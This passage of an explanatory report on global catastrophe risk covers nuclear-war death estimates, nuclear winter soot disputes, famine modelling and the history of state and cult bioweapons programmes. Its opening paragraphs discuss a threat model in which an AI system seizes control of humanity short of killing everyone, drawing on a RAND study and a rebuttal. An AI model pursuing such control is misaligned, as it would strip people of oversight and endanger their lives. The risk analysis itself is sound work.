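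The reply's larger objection is that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. It cites the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once a system had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so RAND's threshold is far too high.

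One reader who commented on the post thought this unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone. Another wanted a concrete counterexample, because even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools. The Rotterdam comparison also assumes a lot. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could keep bombing, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI system could acquire that kind of power. Still, the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that losing control of AI would be survivable because the study found that killing all humans at once would be very hard.

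People who worry about AI often decline to give the detailed scenario that RAND asked for. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the arguments as science fiction. The lack of a scenario is some evidence against a danger, because people have looked for one and had good reason to publish it. But it doesn't set an upper limit on the danger, because the search covers only what the searchers thought of, as Castle Bravo illustrates.

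The Observatory also says that the full report describes the danger as more serious than Vermeer's article does. Of three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, the report treats two as serious risks. The only reason it doesn't call them existential is that a single nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone.

### From everyone to a tenth

That reservation settles the question for extinction but doesn't matter for the one-tenth threshold. RAND could rule out a route to extinction by showing that a few thousand people would survive it, but an analyst ruling out the same route at one-tenth must show that about 7.47 billion would. A catastrophe that left just under 90% of humanity alive would fall far short of extinction but still cross the threshold.

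RAND's team thought nuclear war was the only one of the three routes that could not cause extinction, though Vermeer still describes its result as cataclysmic. If Xia's team is right about the famine that could follow, a war between Russia and the United States would kill six times as many people as the one-tenth threshold requires. Deliberate warming was the strongest candidate for extinction, but it may not meet the threshold, because heat takes time to build up and the threshold allows only five years. Ranking the three routes by RAND's verdicts on extinction would therefore put them in the wrong order for judging which could kill a tenth of humanity.

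Killing a tenth of humanity also wouldn't require all four of the capabilities needed for extinction. The world would still have engineers and power stations, so an AI system would not need to survive without them. Nobody would need to aim at extinction, either. RAND stresses that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but governments could blunder into a nuclear war over a border or a false alarm without anyone wanting 830 million deaths. Finding that AI systems lack these two capabilities would therefore offer reassurance about extinction but very little about smaller catastrophes.

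A crude upper-bound calculation doesn't rule out nuclear war as a way to kill a tenth of humanity. The Hiroshima bomb had killed up to about 140,000 people by the end of 1945. If each of the world's roughly 12,500 warheads killed that many, the total would be 1.75 billion, about twice the threshold, without counting anyone who starved afterwards. As in the lightning example, this doesn't show that a nuclear war would kill that many people. Many of the warheads are in storage, no war would use them all, and their effects would overlap. To go further, an analyst has to estimate what a war would probably do instead of calculating an upper limit.

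## How are deaths from a nuclear war estimated?

Researchers use quite different methods to estimate the direct and indirect deaths from a nuclear war. Direct deaths come from the blast, heat and radiation of the explosions, mostly within hours or weeks. Indirect deaths come later, often in countries that took no part in the war, and in the largest published estimates nearly all of them are from hunger. The estimate of indirect deaths can be many times larger than that of direct deaths, and it is much less certain.

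### Deaths from the explosions

To calculate direct deaths, an analyst first chooses a scenario, meaning how many weapons explode, how powerful they are and where. The analyst then divides the area around each explosion into zones according to the strength of the blast, heat and radiation, looks up how many people live in each zone, and multiplies by the share of them likely to die:

direct deaths = sum over all zones of (people in the zone × share who die)

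Suppose 20,000 people live in an inner zone where 90% die, and 100,000 live in an outer zone where 20% die. The inner zone contributes 18,000 deaths and the outer zone 20,000. Although most people in the outer zone survive, it accounts for more than half of the deaths, so a small change in its assumed death rate can change the total substantially.

The death rates come mostly from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only cities ever attacked with nuclear weapons. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (US National Academies, 2025) puts the immediate toll in the two cities together at roughly 100,000 to 200,000 and notes that the number is still disputed. The data behind every direct estimate are therefore uncertain by a factor of two. Analysts also have to assume that people in modern concrete buildings would die at rates similar to those of people in the wooden houses of 1945, and enlarge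 the zones for weapons several times more powerful.

Published totals vary widely. *Plan A* (2019), a Princeton University simulation of a war between Russia and NATO, estimated 34 million deaths in the first few hours. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), by Xia, Robock and colleagues, lists direct deaths for six wars, taken from earlier studies. These range from 27 million in a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons to 360 million in a war between Russia and the United States and its allies with 4,400 weapons. The estimates of 34 million and 360 million differ more because of assumptions about the war than because of any disagreement about physics.

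The highest of these figures is 43% of 830 million, and doubling it to allow for the uncertainty in the Japanese data would still leave it below the one-tenth threshold. On these estimates, a nuclear war would cross that threshold only if many more people died afterwards. Some would die because they lacked hospitals, clean water or shelter from fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after an explosion. But researchers who expect billions of deaths expect them to come from famine.

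### Six stages from the weapons to the deaths

Soot from burning cities would cause the famine. If enough of it reached the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, it would dim the sun around the world and crops would fail. Researchers call the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere the soot injection and measure it in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence for this chain of events. Their June 2025 report divides the chain into six stages, and the kind of evidence available differs a great deal from one stage to the next.

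Researchers have fair estimates of how many warheads each country owns, but they have to judge how many it would use. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire all of them. The National Academies committee thought about half was more plausible, because a government would want to keep some in reserve against other enemies.

**Fires.** Scientists have measured the smoke from many forest fires and know fairly well how vegetation burns. They know much less about how cities burn, because the amount of burnable material varies from place to place and has changed since the 1940s. A blast wave can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts a larger fire. Nobody knows whether firefighters could do much afterwards.

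Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that rises into the stratosphere can stay there for years. Existing atmospheric models can predict how high a plume will rise if they have the right information about the fire's heat, but researchers lack that information.

Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 provided some direct evidence that smoke can climb into the stratosphere. Sunlight warmed the dark smoke, the warm air carried it upwards, and it drifted around the world for months. But those fires put between 0.006 and 0.02 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, at least 250 times less than the smallest amount in Xia's calculations.

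**Climate.** Scientists understand this stage best. They have decades of experience with climate models and can check them against volcanic eruptions. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, crops failed as far away as New England. The comparison is imperfect because volcanoes cool the Earth with droplets of sulphuric acid, which behave differently from soot. The committee also found that estimates of the ocean's response relied on a single model.

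**Ecosystems.** Researchers have studied how plants respond to slow warming for years but have done very little work on sudden cooling, and they can't predict its effects just by reversing the warming results. Plants in dry regions might even grow better, because cooler air draws less water from the soil.

The number of people who starve after a nuclear war depends on whether governments ration food, whether countries keep trading, and whether farmers can get fuel and fertiliser. No model reliably predicts these things.

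According to the National Academies committee, uncertainty is greatest in the fires and their emissions, and again at the end of the chain, where food supplies and human behaviour come in. It also builds up along the way. The soot injection alone is a product of several uncertain quantities:

soot injection = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne of fuel × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere

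If each of the five factors could be twice or half the best guess, their product could be up to 32 times too high or too low. In practice the errors would partly cancel, but an error of ten times in either direction would not be surprising.

The committee described four scenarios for other researchers to model: a large war with 2,000 warheads, a medium one with 400, a small regional war with 150, and a single explosion. It did no modelling of its own and did not connect any scenario to an amount of soot, a drop in temperature or a number of deaths. Its instructions also excluded radioactive fallout. The report therefore contains no death toll, and because it found the effects very uncertain, it does not support claims that nuclear winter is a myth or that it is certain.

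### From soot to famine

Xia's team took six soot injections from earlier studies as given and calculated how each would affect the world's food supply. They used a climate model to estimate changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, then fed these into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They assumed that all other crops would suffer the average loss of those four. A separate model covered sea fishing, and they assumed that meat, milk and eggs would decline in line with animal feed.

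For the smallest injection, 5 Tg, the air over farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C and crops yielded on average 7% fewer calories over the first five years. That would be the largest fall since records began in 1961. At 47 Tg the loss reached 50%. At 150 Tg the air over farmland cooled by nearly 15°C, and crops yielded about 90% fewer calories by the third or fourth year.

The team then turned calories into deaths with a simple rule. They assumed that a country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough for normal activity, to as many people as it can, and nothing to anyone else:

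famine deaths in a country = population − (kilocalories available per day ÷ 1,911)

If a country has enough food for everybody, the rule gives zero deaths. For an invented country of 50 million people with 60 billion kilocalories a day, it gives 31.4 million survivors and 18.6 million deaths. No government would share out food like this, but the rule doesn't necessarily exaggerate the deaths. If the food were divided equally, everyone would get 1,200 kilocalories a day, barely enough to keep a resting body going, and all 50 million would lose weight.

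Xia and colleagues estimate how many people would die by the end of the second year. The table shows their results for a world that switches half its animal feed grain to human use. The direct deaths are from the war they paired with each amount of soot.

| Soot injection (Tg) | Weapons | Direct deaths (millions) | Famine deaths if trade stops (millions) | Famine deaths if trade continues (millions) |
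|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 | 255 | 4 |
| 16 | 250 | 52 | 926 | 626 |
| 27 | 250 | 97 | 1,426 | 1,162 |
| 37 | 250 | 127 | 2,081 | 1,861 |
| 47 | 500 | 164 | 2,512 | 2,353 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 | 5,341 | 5,321 |

All but the last row describe a war between India and Pakistan. The three wars with 250 weapons differ in how powerful the weapons are. The widely reported figure of more than 2 billion deaths from such a war comes from the 37 and 47 Tg rows, where trade has stopped.

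Famine deaths pass 830 million between 5 and 16 Tg if trade stops, and between 16 and 27 Tg if it continues. Drawing a straight line between neighbouring rows puts the crossing at about 14 Tg without trade and 20 Tg with it, though the true relationship may not be linear.

The team used food and population data for 2010, when the countries they studied had 6.7 billion people, a tenth of which is 670 million. Measured against that population, famine deaths reach a tenth with less soot, at about 12 Tg without trade and 17 Tg with it. The 16 Tg case with trade then falls almost exactly on the threshold. Its 626 million famine deaths are 9.3% of the population, and adding the 52 million direct deaths brings the total to 10.1%, though this counts some people twice because the team did not subtract the direct deaths from the number who needed feeding. Which side of the threshold such a close case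 falls on is not meaningful.

### What the famine figures assume

Trade affects famine deaths most when there is little soot. With 5 Tg of soot, stopping trade multiplies famine deaths by about 60. With 150 Tg, stopping trade changes the number of deaths by less than 1%, because almost no country has food left to export.

Most of the deaths estimated for a 5 Tg war without trade come from the assumption that trade stops, rather than from the change in climate. Xia's team calculated that if all food trade had stopped in 2010, with normal harvests and no war, countries could have fed only 94.8% of their people from their own production. The other 5.2% are about 350 million people, many of them in countries that import much of their food. The estimate for a 5 Tg war without trade is 409 million deaths if farmers go on raising animals as usual.

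A nuclear war might kill a tenth of humanity even without a nuclear winter, so disproving nuclear winter would not be enough to rule out this pathway. In the largest war scenario, 360 million people die directly. If that war ended all food trade for two years but had no effect on the weather, roughly 350 million more could starve. The total would be about 710 million, slightly over a tenth of the 2010 population. This sum is crude because it ignores any overlap between the two groups and relies on the extreme assumption of a complete, lasting halt to trade.

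Estimated deaths also depend on what happens to farm animals. At 16 Tg without trade, Xia and colleagues estimated 1,249 million famine deaths if farmers kept feeding their animals as before. If people ate half of the feed grain and animals ate the other half, the estimate fell to 926 million. It was higher, at 1,122 million, if all the animals were slaughtered in the first year, because people still ate only half of the grain and the rest went unused.

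The team assumed that people would use up all stored food in the first year and that the deaths would follow in the second. A country that rationed its stores strictly could make them last longer, giving it time to reorganise farming. But the cold lasts for more than five years in the simulations, so stores alone would mostly postpone the famine.

Some of the factors the team left out would make the outcome worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, ultraviolet damage to crops, and frosts that kill plants outright. All of the results also depend on one crop model, though when the team compared it with six others at 5 Tg, it gave smaller losses than their average.

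### Would people adapt?

The strongest evidence that people could avoid famine comes from the same study, in which Xia's team also calculated what would happen if the world pooled its food and shared it equally. At 5 Tg there would be enough for everyone to live normally without any other change. At 16 Tg there would be enough if households, which waste a fifth of their food, halved that waste. Even at 47 Tg there would be enough if people also ate all the grain now grown for animals and wasted nothing. The estimated death toll from hunger at 47 Tg is therefore either zero or 2.5 billion, depending on how people behave.

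The team did not model other ways of adapting. Farmers could plant varieties that tolerate cold, move crops towards warmer regions or build greenhouses. People could eat more seaweed, mushrooms and insects, or protein from bacteria grown on natural gas. Some of these foods need little or no sunlight. People in New England adapted on a small scale after the Tambora eruption. Farmers sold the animals they could no longer feed, and people ate fish they had previously thought inedible.

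The main reasons not to rely on this are the lack of time and the difficulty of cooperation. New factories and farms would have to produce food on a huge scale by the second year, after the war had damaged industry and broken supply lines. Countries would also have to share food, but between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world produced more than enough for everyone. Governments seem unlikely to share more generously while their own harvests are failing. They might share food better within their borders, since wartime rationing has often worked.

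The amount of adaptation needed depends on the amount of soot. With 16 Tg and no trade, saving about one in six of the people who would otherwise starve would keep total deaths, including direct ones, below 830 million. At 47 Tg it would take about three in four, and at 150 Tg about nine in ten. It seems quite likely that people would manage to save one in six. Saving nine in ten would require feeding billions of people through several years with almost no harvests, and nobody has shown that this can be done.

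Adaptation could well determine whether a war that produces 10 or 20 Tg of soot kills a tenth of humanity, but it probably wouldn't keep deaths from a 150 Tg war below that threshold.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

All of this takes the soot injection as given, and that is the number scientists dispute most. They have done so since the 1980s, when nuclear arsenals were far larger. In 1983 a group that included Richard Turco, Owen Toon and the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that a large war would produce about 225 Tg of smoke, and that inland temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere could fall to −23°C. They called the result nuclear winter. Two years later the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, gave a range of 20 to 650 Tg of smoke for the wars it considered. (These figures are not directly comparable with Xia's, because smoke contains much besides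 black soot, and much of it would never reach the stratosphere.)

The present dispute centres on a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Toon and colleagues estimated in 2007 that such a war could produce about 5 Tg of soot. They assumed that each explosion would burn an area about as large as the one burned in Hiroshima, containing 11 tonnes of burnable material per resident. They expected most of the soot to reach the middle or upper part of the lower atmosphere, from which sunlight could lift it into the stratosphere. In a companion study, Alan Robock and colleagues put 5 Tg of soot at that height in a climate model, and the simulated world cooled by 1.25°C.

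In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, modelled how fire would spread through an American suburb and how high the smoke would rise. Most of the smoke stayed below 12 kilometres, roughly the top of the layer where weather occurs. According to the National Academies' summary, 0.20 to 0.24 Tg rose higher. That is less than a twentieth of Toon's figure, and the simulated effects on temperature, sunlight and rain were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

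Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in the same journal in 2019. They mainly objected that the simulated suburb contained too little fuel for a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from every side, so the result did not apply to places with more to burn. Reisner's team stood by its conclusion. Simulating a fire is better than assuming how high its smoke will rise, but even a detailed simulation can mislead if the fire it models is unrepresentative.

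The two groups largely agree about how the climate would respond to soot in the stratosphere. Reisner's team also ran a case in which 5 Tg of soot did reach the stratosphere, and found cooling of up to 2°C, if anything more than Robock had found. They and Robock also got similar figures for the loss of sunlight at the ground, 13 and 15 watts per square metre. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about the second and third stages of the chain, the fires and the rise of the smoke.

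The National Academies committee did not side with either Los Alamos or its critics. It said that reasonable assumptions about the smoke can lead to "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario", and that existing models of how fires start and spread are often inadequate for predicting how high the smoke would go. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists do in their comparison projects. If Los Alamos and its critics simulated the same fire with the same fuel, they could learn how much of the gap between their results comes from the fuel and how much from the models.

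The disagreement over soot affects whether a nuclear war would reach the one-tenth threshold. Nobody has shown that Reisner's result applies to a large war. If it did, and the estimate of 150 Tg shrank in the same proportion, 6 or 7 Tg would remain, not far above the smallest case in Xia's table. Famine and direct deaths together would then total less than 500 million if trade continued, which is well below the threshold. Without trade, they would total around 700 million, which is close to it. If Toon and Robock are right about the soot, a large war would kill several times the threshold number, and some wars between India and Pakistan would also exceed it.

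### Does it matter who pays the scientists?

Ross (2025), a historian of science, argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists' positions in this dispute correspond to where they work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that a nuclear war would cause severe cooling. Scientists at the weapons laboratories, chiefly Los Alamos and Livermore, have generally found that it would not, or have stressed the uncertainty.

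Both camps have something at stake. If the smoke from a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, then striking first is close to suicide. Sagan made this argument in the 1980s, and Robock and Toon later called it "self-assured destruction". The argument weakens the case for the weapons that the laboratories design. Sagan's chief opponent, Edward Teller of Livermore, called him a "propagandizer". But Teller mostly avoided saying that the cooling would not happen, and argued instead that there were too many uncertainties to know.

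Ross is harder on the laboratories than on their critics. The laboratories have far more money and computing power than the university researchers but don't collaborate with them, so the researchers learn about the laboratories' work from conference talks and publications. In 2023, a Los Alamos scientist told the Academies' committee that researchers ought to be even-handed because of what their findings imply for national security. Ross replies that preferring moderate estimates to severe ones, whatever the evidence shows, is itself a bias.

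The pattern is real, and it is a good reason to want results from people with no stake in the answer. But it doesn't show how much soot a burning city produces, and Reisner's employer has no bearing on whether his simulation has too little fuel in it. The pattern also doesn't always hold, since a weapons laboratory found up to 2°C of cooling from 5 Tg of soot. Ross accepts that criticism of the university scientists is often legitimate and that neither side has been politically neutral. The same scrutiny could apply to Ross's article, which was published by the Arms Control Association, a group that promotes arms control.

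A more practical worry is that few people do this work. Robock, Toon and Bardeen, who wrote the reply to Reisner, also co-wrote Xia's famine study, which takes its soot injections from their earlier papers. One network of researchers has studied each step from smoke to cooling to famine, but a newspaper reader who sees separate headlines about them may think that several teams reached the same conclusion independently.

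### Research since the 2025 report

*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates deaths from skin cancer caused by ultraviolet light, which earlier estimates had left out. Soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which normally shields people from this light. A war that put 5 Tg of soot into the atmosphere would cause an estimated 5,300 to 9,800 extra skin cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century. With 150 Tg, the paper estimates about 8,500 fewer such deaths than usual in the first 15 years, because the soot would block so much sunlight.

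The calculation assumes that people would still spend as much time outdoors as before, and it doesn't account for people who would already have died in the war or the famine. The result hardly matters for the one-tenth threshold, because 75,000 deaths is less than a ten-thousandth of 830 million and most of them would come too late to count. Ultraviolet damage to crops could matter far more, but Xu and colleagues leave that for later research.

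Their estimates depend on how much ozone would be lost. Earlier simulations of a 5 Tg war had found a loss of about a quarter of the world's ozone, but they left out the chlorine and bromine that burning cities would release, much as the yield calculations for Castle Bravo had left out a reaction. When another team added these chemicals, the simulated loss rose to about 40%.

The next large assessment is due in 2027 from a United Nations scientific panel. The General Assembly set up the panel in December 2024 to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war on a local, regional and planetary scale. It will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. Ross notes that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, while the United States abstained.

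## What do past weapons programmes show about what organisations can do?

With a deliberate pandemic, unlike a nuclear war, the first doubt is whether any state or group could make a working weapon. The best evidence comes from the governments, and the one cult, that spent years trying to make biological weapons.

The best-known comparison of past biological weapons programmes is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University. She spent two years in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had made some of its biological weapons, and interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. She argues that programmes with plenty of money and materials still fell short because results depended on practical skill, competent management, good teamwork and years of uninterrupted work, all of which secrecy damaged.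 She disagrees with American officials, who had been saying since the 1980s that anyone with the organisms, the equipment and the published science could make such a weapon. She first made her case in an article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012).

### What written instructions leave out

Much of her argument concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and pass on in person. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, Nolan's (2016) review of the book, compares this skill to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual.

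Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics in a January 2024 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such good measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals that Western physicists suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet physicists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. The crystal hung from a thread, which the Soviet team had greased with oil from their own skin instead of animal fat. Even after watching the demonstration, the British physicists needed about a year to match the results.

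A weapon requires many kinds of specialist, and some of the knowledge is spread across the team, so no single member has all of it. This shared knowledge tends to vanish when the team breaks up, and individual skills fade without practice. In the book discussion *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), the historian Alex Spelling notes that the United States struggled in the early 2000s to reproduce a foam for its Trident missile warheads because many of the specialists had retired.

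The Soviet biological programme had the same trouble when it moved work between sites. A Russian institute designed a weapon and sent 400 pages of documents to a factory in Kazakhstan, which made no progress for two years. The designers then joined the factory's staff, and together they took another three years to produce a weapon, which differed from the original. At another Soviet centre, leading civilian scientists spent five years learning weapons work, even with experienced people to teach them. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

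Even experts can forget how much they know. An interviewer asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a kind of weapon he knew well, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something else at each stage that the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

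These cases show that documents are not enough, but they don't show that the missing knowledge is impossible to acquire. The British physicists succeeded after a year, the factory in Kazakhstan after five, and the Americans after about twenty. Acquiring tacit knowledge therefore seems to take a lot of time and people rather than being impossible, and what matters is how often organisations manage to do it.

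### Five programmes

The table gives Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's figures for the five programmes she studied. The sums come from different decades, so comparisons between them are rough.

| Programme | Duration | Size | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 years, to 1969 | About $700 million | Weapons for the armed forces | A small stock of bombs that did not meet military needs |
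| Soviet Union | About 60 years, to the early 1990s | About $35 billion, thousands of staff | Weapons for war, with a new generation from the 1970s | Several working weapons, but not the new generation |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years, about 100 staff | Weapons for the armed forces | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Mainly assassination | Poisons for assassination |
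| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Mass killing | No working weapon |

The American biological weapons programme could recruit from the country's best universities and, after an overly secretive start, let its scientists talk to one another and to outside academics. But it lacked steady direction. About a dozen agencies had a say in it, the armed services competed with each other, and repeated reorganisations interrupted the work. The wartime nuclear project had General Leslie Groves, who told politicians what the scientists could and couldn't do and kept the money coming. Nobody did this for the biological programme, so its projects stopped and started.

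Soviet leaders gave their programme money and priority but kept its scientists apart, so that nobody would know too much. The KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. According to Nolan, some scientists falsified results to protect themselves or their programme, and others followed orders they knew would lead to failure. Results improved when the government relaxed the rules and let people talk. A few directors did good work at their own sites, but the programme was too fragmented for that work to spread.

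By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting twenty years earlier. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, but secretly expanded its programme. Over the next two decades it failed to produce the new generation of weapons it wanted.

Iraq's programme started with some competent scientists, but the regime replaced them with people loyal to the ruling Ba'ath Party. Its specialists were often trained in unrelated fields, and the threat of violence made honest reporting dangerous. In South Africa, by contrast, politicians and generals left the programme alone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says its director used this freedom for personal gain, though a South African court acquitted him of fraud in 2002. At one point a dentist ran one of the facilities because the director trusted him.

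The cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government, according to Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*. It had money and several fairly undisturbed years, but almost nobody with relevant training. The cult punished failure, so members reported invented results, and it lost practical know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Repeated failure did not discourage the cult, and the lack of consequences emboldened it. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon instead and killed at least 13 people. Bleek concludes that failed attacks may be a warning of later, more successful ones.

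The comparison between the superpowers supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of money, since the Soviet Union spent about fifty times as much as the United States and didn't get fifty times the result. The five programmes together support it less clearly, because the two that produced working weapons also spent the most, lasted the longest and employed the best scientists. Her cases fit equally well with the view that an organisation needs a great deal of money and time, and that what it achieves with them depends on how well it is managed.

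### What secrecy costs

Leaders who fear discovery divide the work among people who don't know what the others are doing, so someone may not learn that a colleague has already solved their problem. Leaders also fill important posts with loyal people, who are often not the most competent available. The threat of an inspection or a police raid can make a group stop work, move, or destroy its own notes. For this reason, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the Biological Weapons Convention has done more good than its critics acknowledge. The treaty has no inspectors, but it forced every later programme into hiding.

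An interviewer on Hear This Idea asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley whether cults and dictatorships simply attract bad managers, in which case the next group might have a good one. She answered that the need to hide leads to bad management whoever is in charge, because any leader of a secret programme has to put loyalty first.

That is convincing for a group hiding from its own country's police, but less so for a state. The Manhattan Project was also secret, yet it employed more than 100,000 people and produced a bomb in about three years. It was hiding from foreign governments, but it had the full support of its own and could recruit almost any physicist it wanted. A state that breaks the treaty today falls between these cases, because it has to hide from foreign intelligence services but controls its own police and universities.

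### Nuclear programmes had the same trouble

The explosive material for a nuclear weapon doesn't occur naturally in a usable form. A state has to make it in specialised plants that are expensive and hard to hide, and other countries try to stop the sale of the equipment. Biological equipment has everyday uses in medicine and industry, so there is no comparable obstacle at the start. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks many analysts therefore assumed that biological weapons must be easy to make, without looking for other obstacles.

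Buying equipment wasn't enough for nuclear programmes either. Libya bought enrichment machinery from a Pakistani smuggling network, but it stayed in its crates, where investigators later found it, because nobody in Libya knew how to use it. Libya also had a bomb design with handwritten notes but couldn't turn it into a weapon. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and received details of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its scientists still had to redo the calculations and experiments they had hoped to skip.

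In 2012, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven states that had started a dedicated nuclear weapons project before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) attributes much of the difference to management. In his account, leaders of many later projects bullied their scientists, promoted favourites and ignored professional advice, and their projects dragged on or collapsed.

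Other differences between the early and later programmes probably explain part of the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, suppliers tightened export controls, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The early states also tended to have stronger industries. However, export controls don't easily explain why the crates in Libya were left unopened.

South Africa's government built six nuclear weapons, while its biological programme produced poisons for assassins. A country's wealth and general competence therefore don't settle the outcome of a particular project. Much depends on what its leaders ask for and whom they put in charge. In Eden and colleagues' discussion, Hymans doubts that the biological programme belongs on a list of failures, because it succeeded at its main task, assassination.

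### How much can five cases show?

Many more states have had biological weapons programmes than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites a study that found 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. It concluded that 23 of them had, or probably had, a programme at some point, three only considered one, and 18 never had one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book covers four of the 23 and has no chapter on Japan, whose army attacked Chinese towns with biological weapons in the 1930s and 1940s and killed at least thousands of people.

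Nobody knows how typical the documented programmes are. Competent programmes that stayed secret would be missing from the record, which would make organisations look less capable than they are. Groups that gave up after a few months would usually be missing too, which would make organisations look more capable. The mistaken suspicions about 18 countries show that outsiders often can't tell whether a programme exists.

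Another problem is that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework allows many possible explanations for only five cases. It has three factors inside a programme (its organisation, its management and the social setting in which people work) and five outside it, such as political priority and foreign help. Even if each factor could only be good or bad, there would be 256 combinations. She attributes the Soviet and Iraqi failures to political interference, the American one to a lack of political support, and the South African one to a lack of supervision. Each explanation is plausible, but a theory is hard to disprove if failure can be explained by either too much control or too little. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, wanted a table that compared every programme on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the factors interact in such complex ways that a table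 might oversimplify them.

Montgomery and Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was so badly organised. Hymans suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because scientists could escape Moscow's attention, while those in Iraq's small programme could not avoid scrutiny. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected this because Soviet officials were present in every facility, and South Africa's programme shows that scientists left alone don't necessarily do good work. She credited the Soviet successes to earlier research and to a few directors and politicians who overcame the system. She may well be right, but then capable individuals can make up for a bad structure, and an outside analyst will seldom know whether a programme has them.

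### What counted as success

Hymans's most important criticism is that the book doesn't clearly define success for a weapons programme. A weapon that falls short of what an army wants can still be able to kill a great many civilians. He pointed to an accident at a Soviet facility in 1979, years before the Soviet military had the weapon it wanted. In his view, the accident could have killed tens of thousands of people in different circumstances.

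Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an accident is not a weapon, and that a footnote in the book defines an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when used, not just contaminate a small area. She accepted that the definition should have been in the main text. By this standard, she said, the United States and the Soviet Union produced working weapons, regardless of what their generals thought, and the other three programmes in the book did not. People who cite the book as proof that biological weapons programmes always fail have therefore misread it.

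None of this shows how well a programme meant to cause a pandemic would do. Armies generally want weapons whose effects they can predict and keep away from their own side. In an essay in the collection that Paxton edited, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that a pathogen able to cause a pandemic would be useless to a state for attack or deterrence, because nobody could control it. If governments agree, few will try to develop one, which is reassuring, but we can then learn little from their past failures about what would happen if one did try. Of the five programmes, only Aum Shinrikyo's belonged to an organisation that hoped to kill most of humanity.

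Another reviewer, Philip Egert, who spent decades in weapons design and policy, doubts that a framework based on states suits terrorist groups. Such groups usually choose simple weapons that work now over a difficult one that might work in many years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley largely agreed, and noted that Aum was more like a state than most terrorist groups are, because it had resources and a stable base. If so, a typical group would probably do worse than Aum did. Hymans goes further and calls the lone terrorist with a basement workshop "a complete Hollywood fantasy". The book has no case study of an individual, so this is an inference from how badly better-equipped organisations have done. The inference is reasonable for people without training, but weaker for a trained insider. The FBI blamed the letters that killed five Americans in 2001 on a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory.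 Five deaths is far fewer than 830 million, but if the FBI was right, this person already had skills that Aum never acquired.

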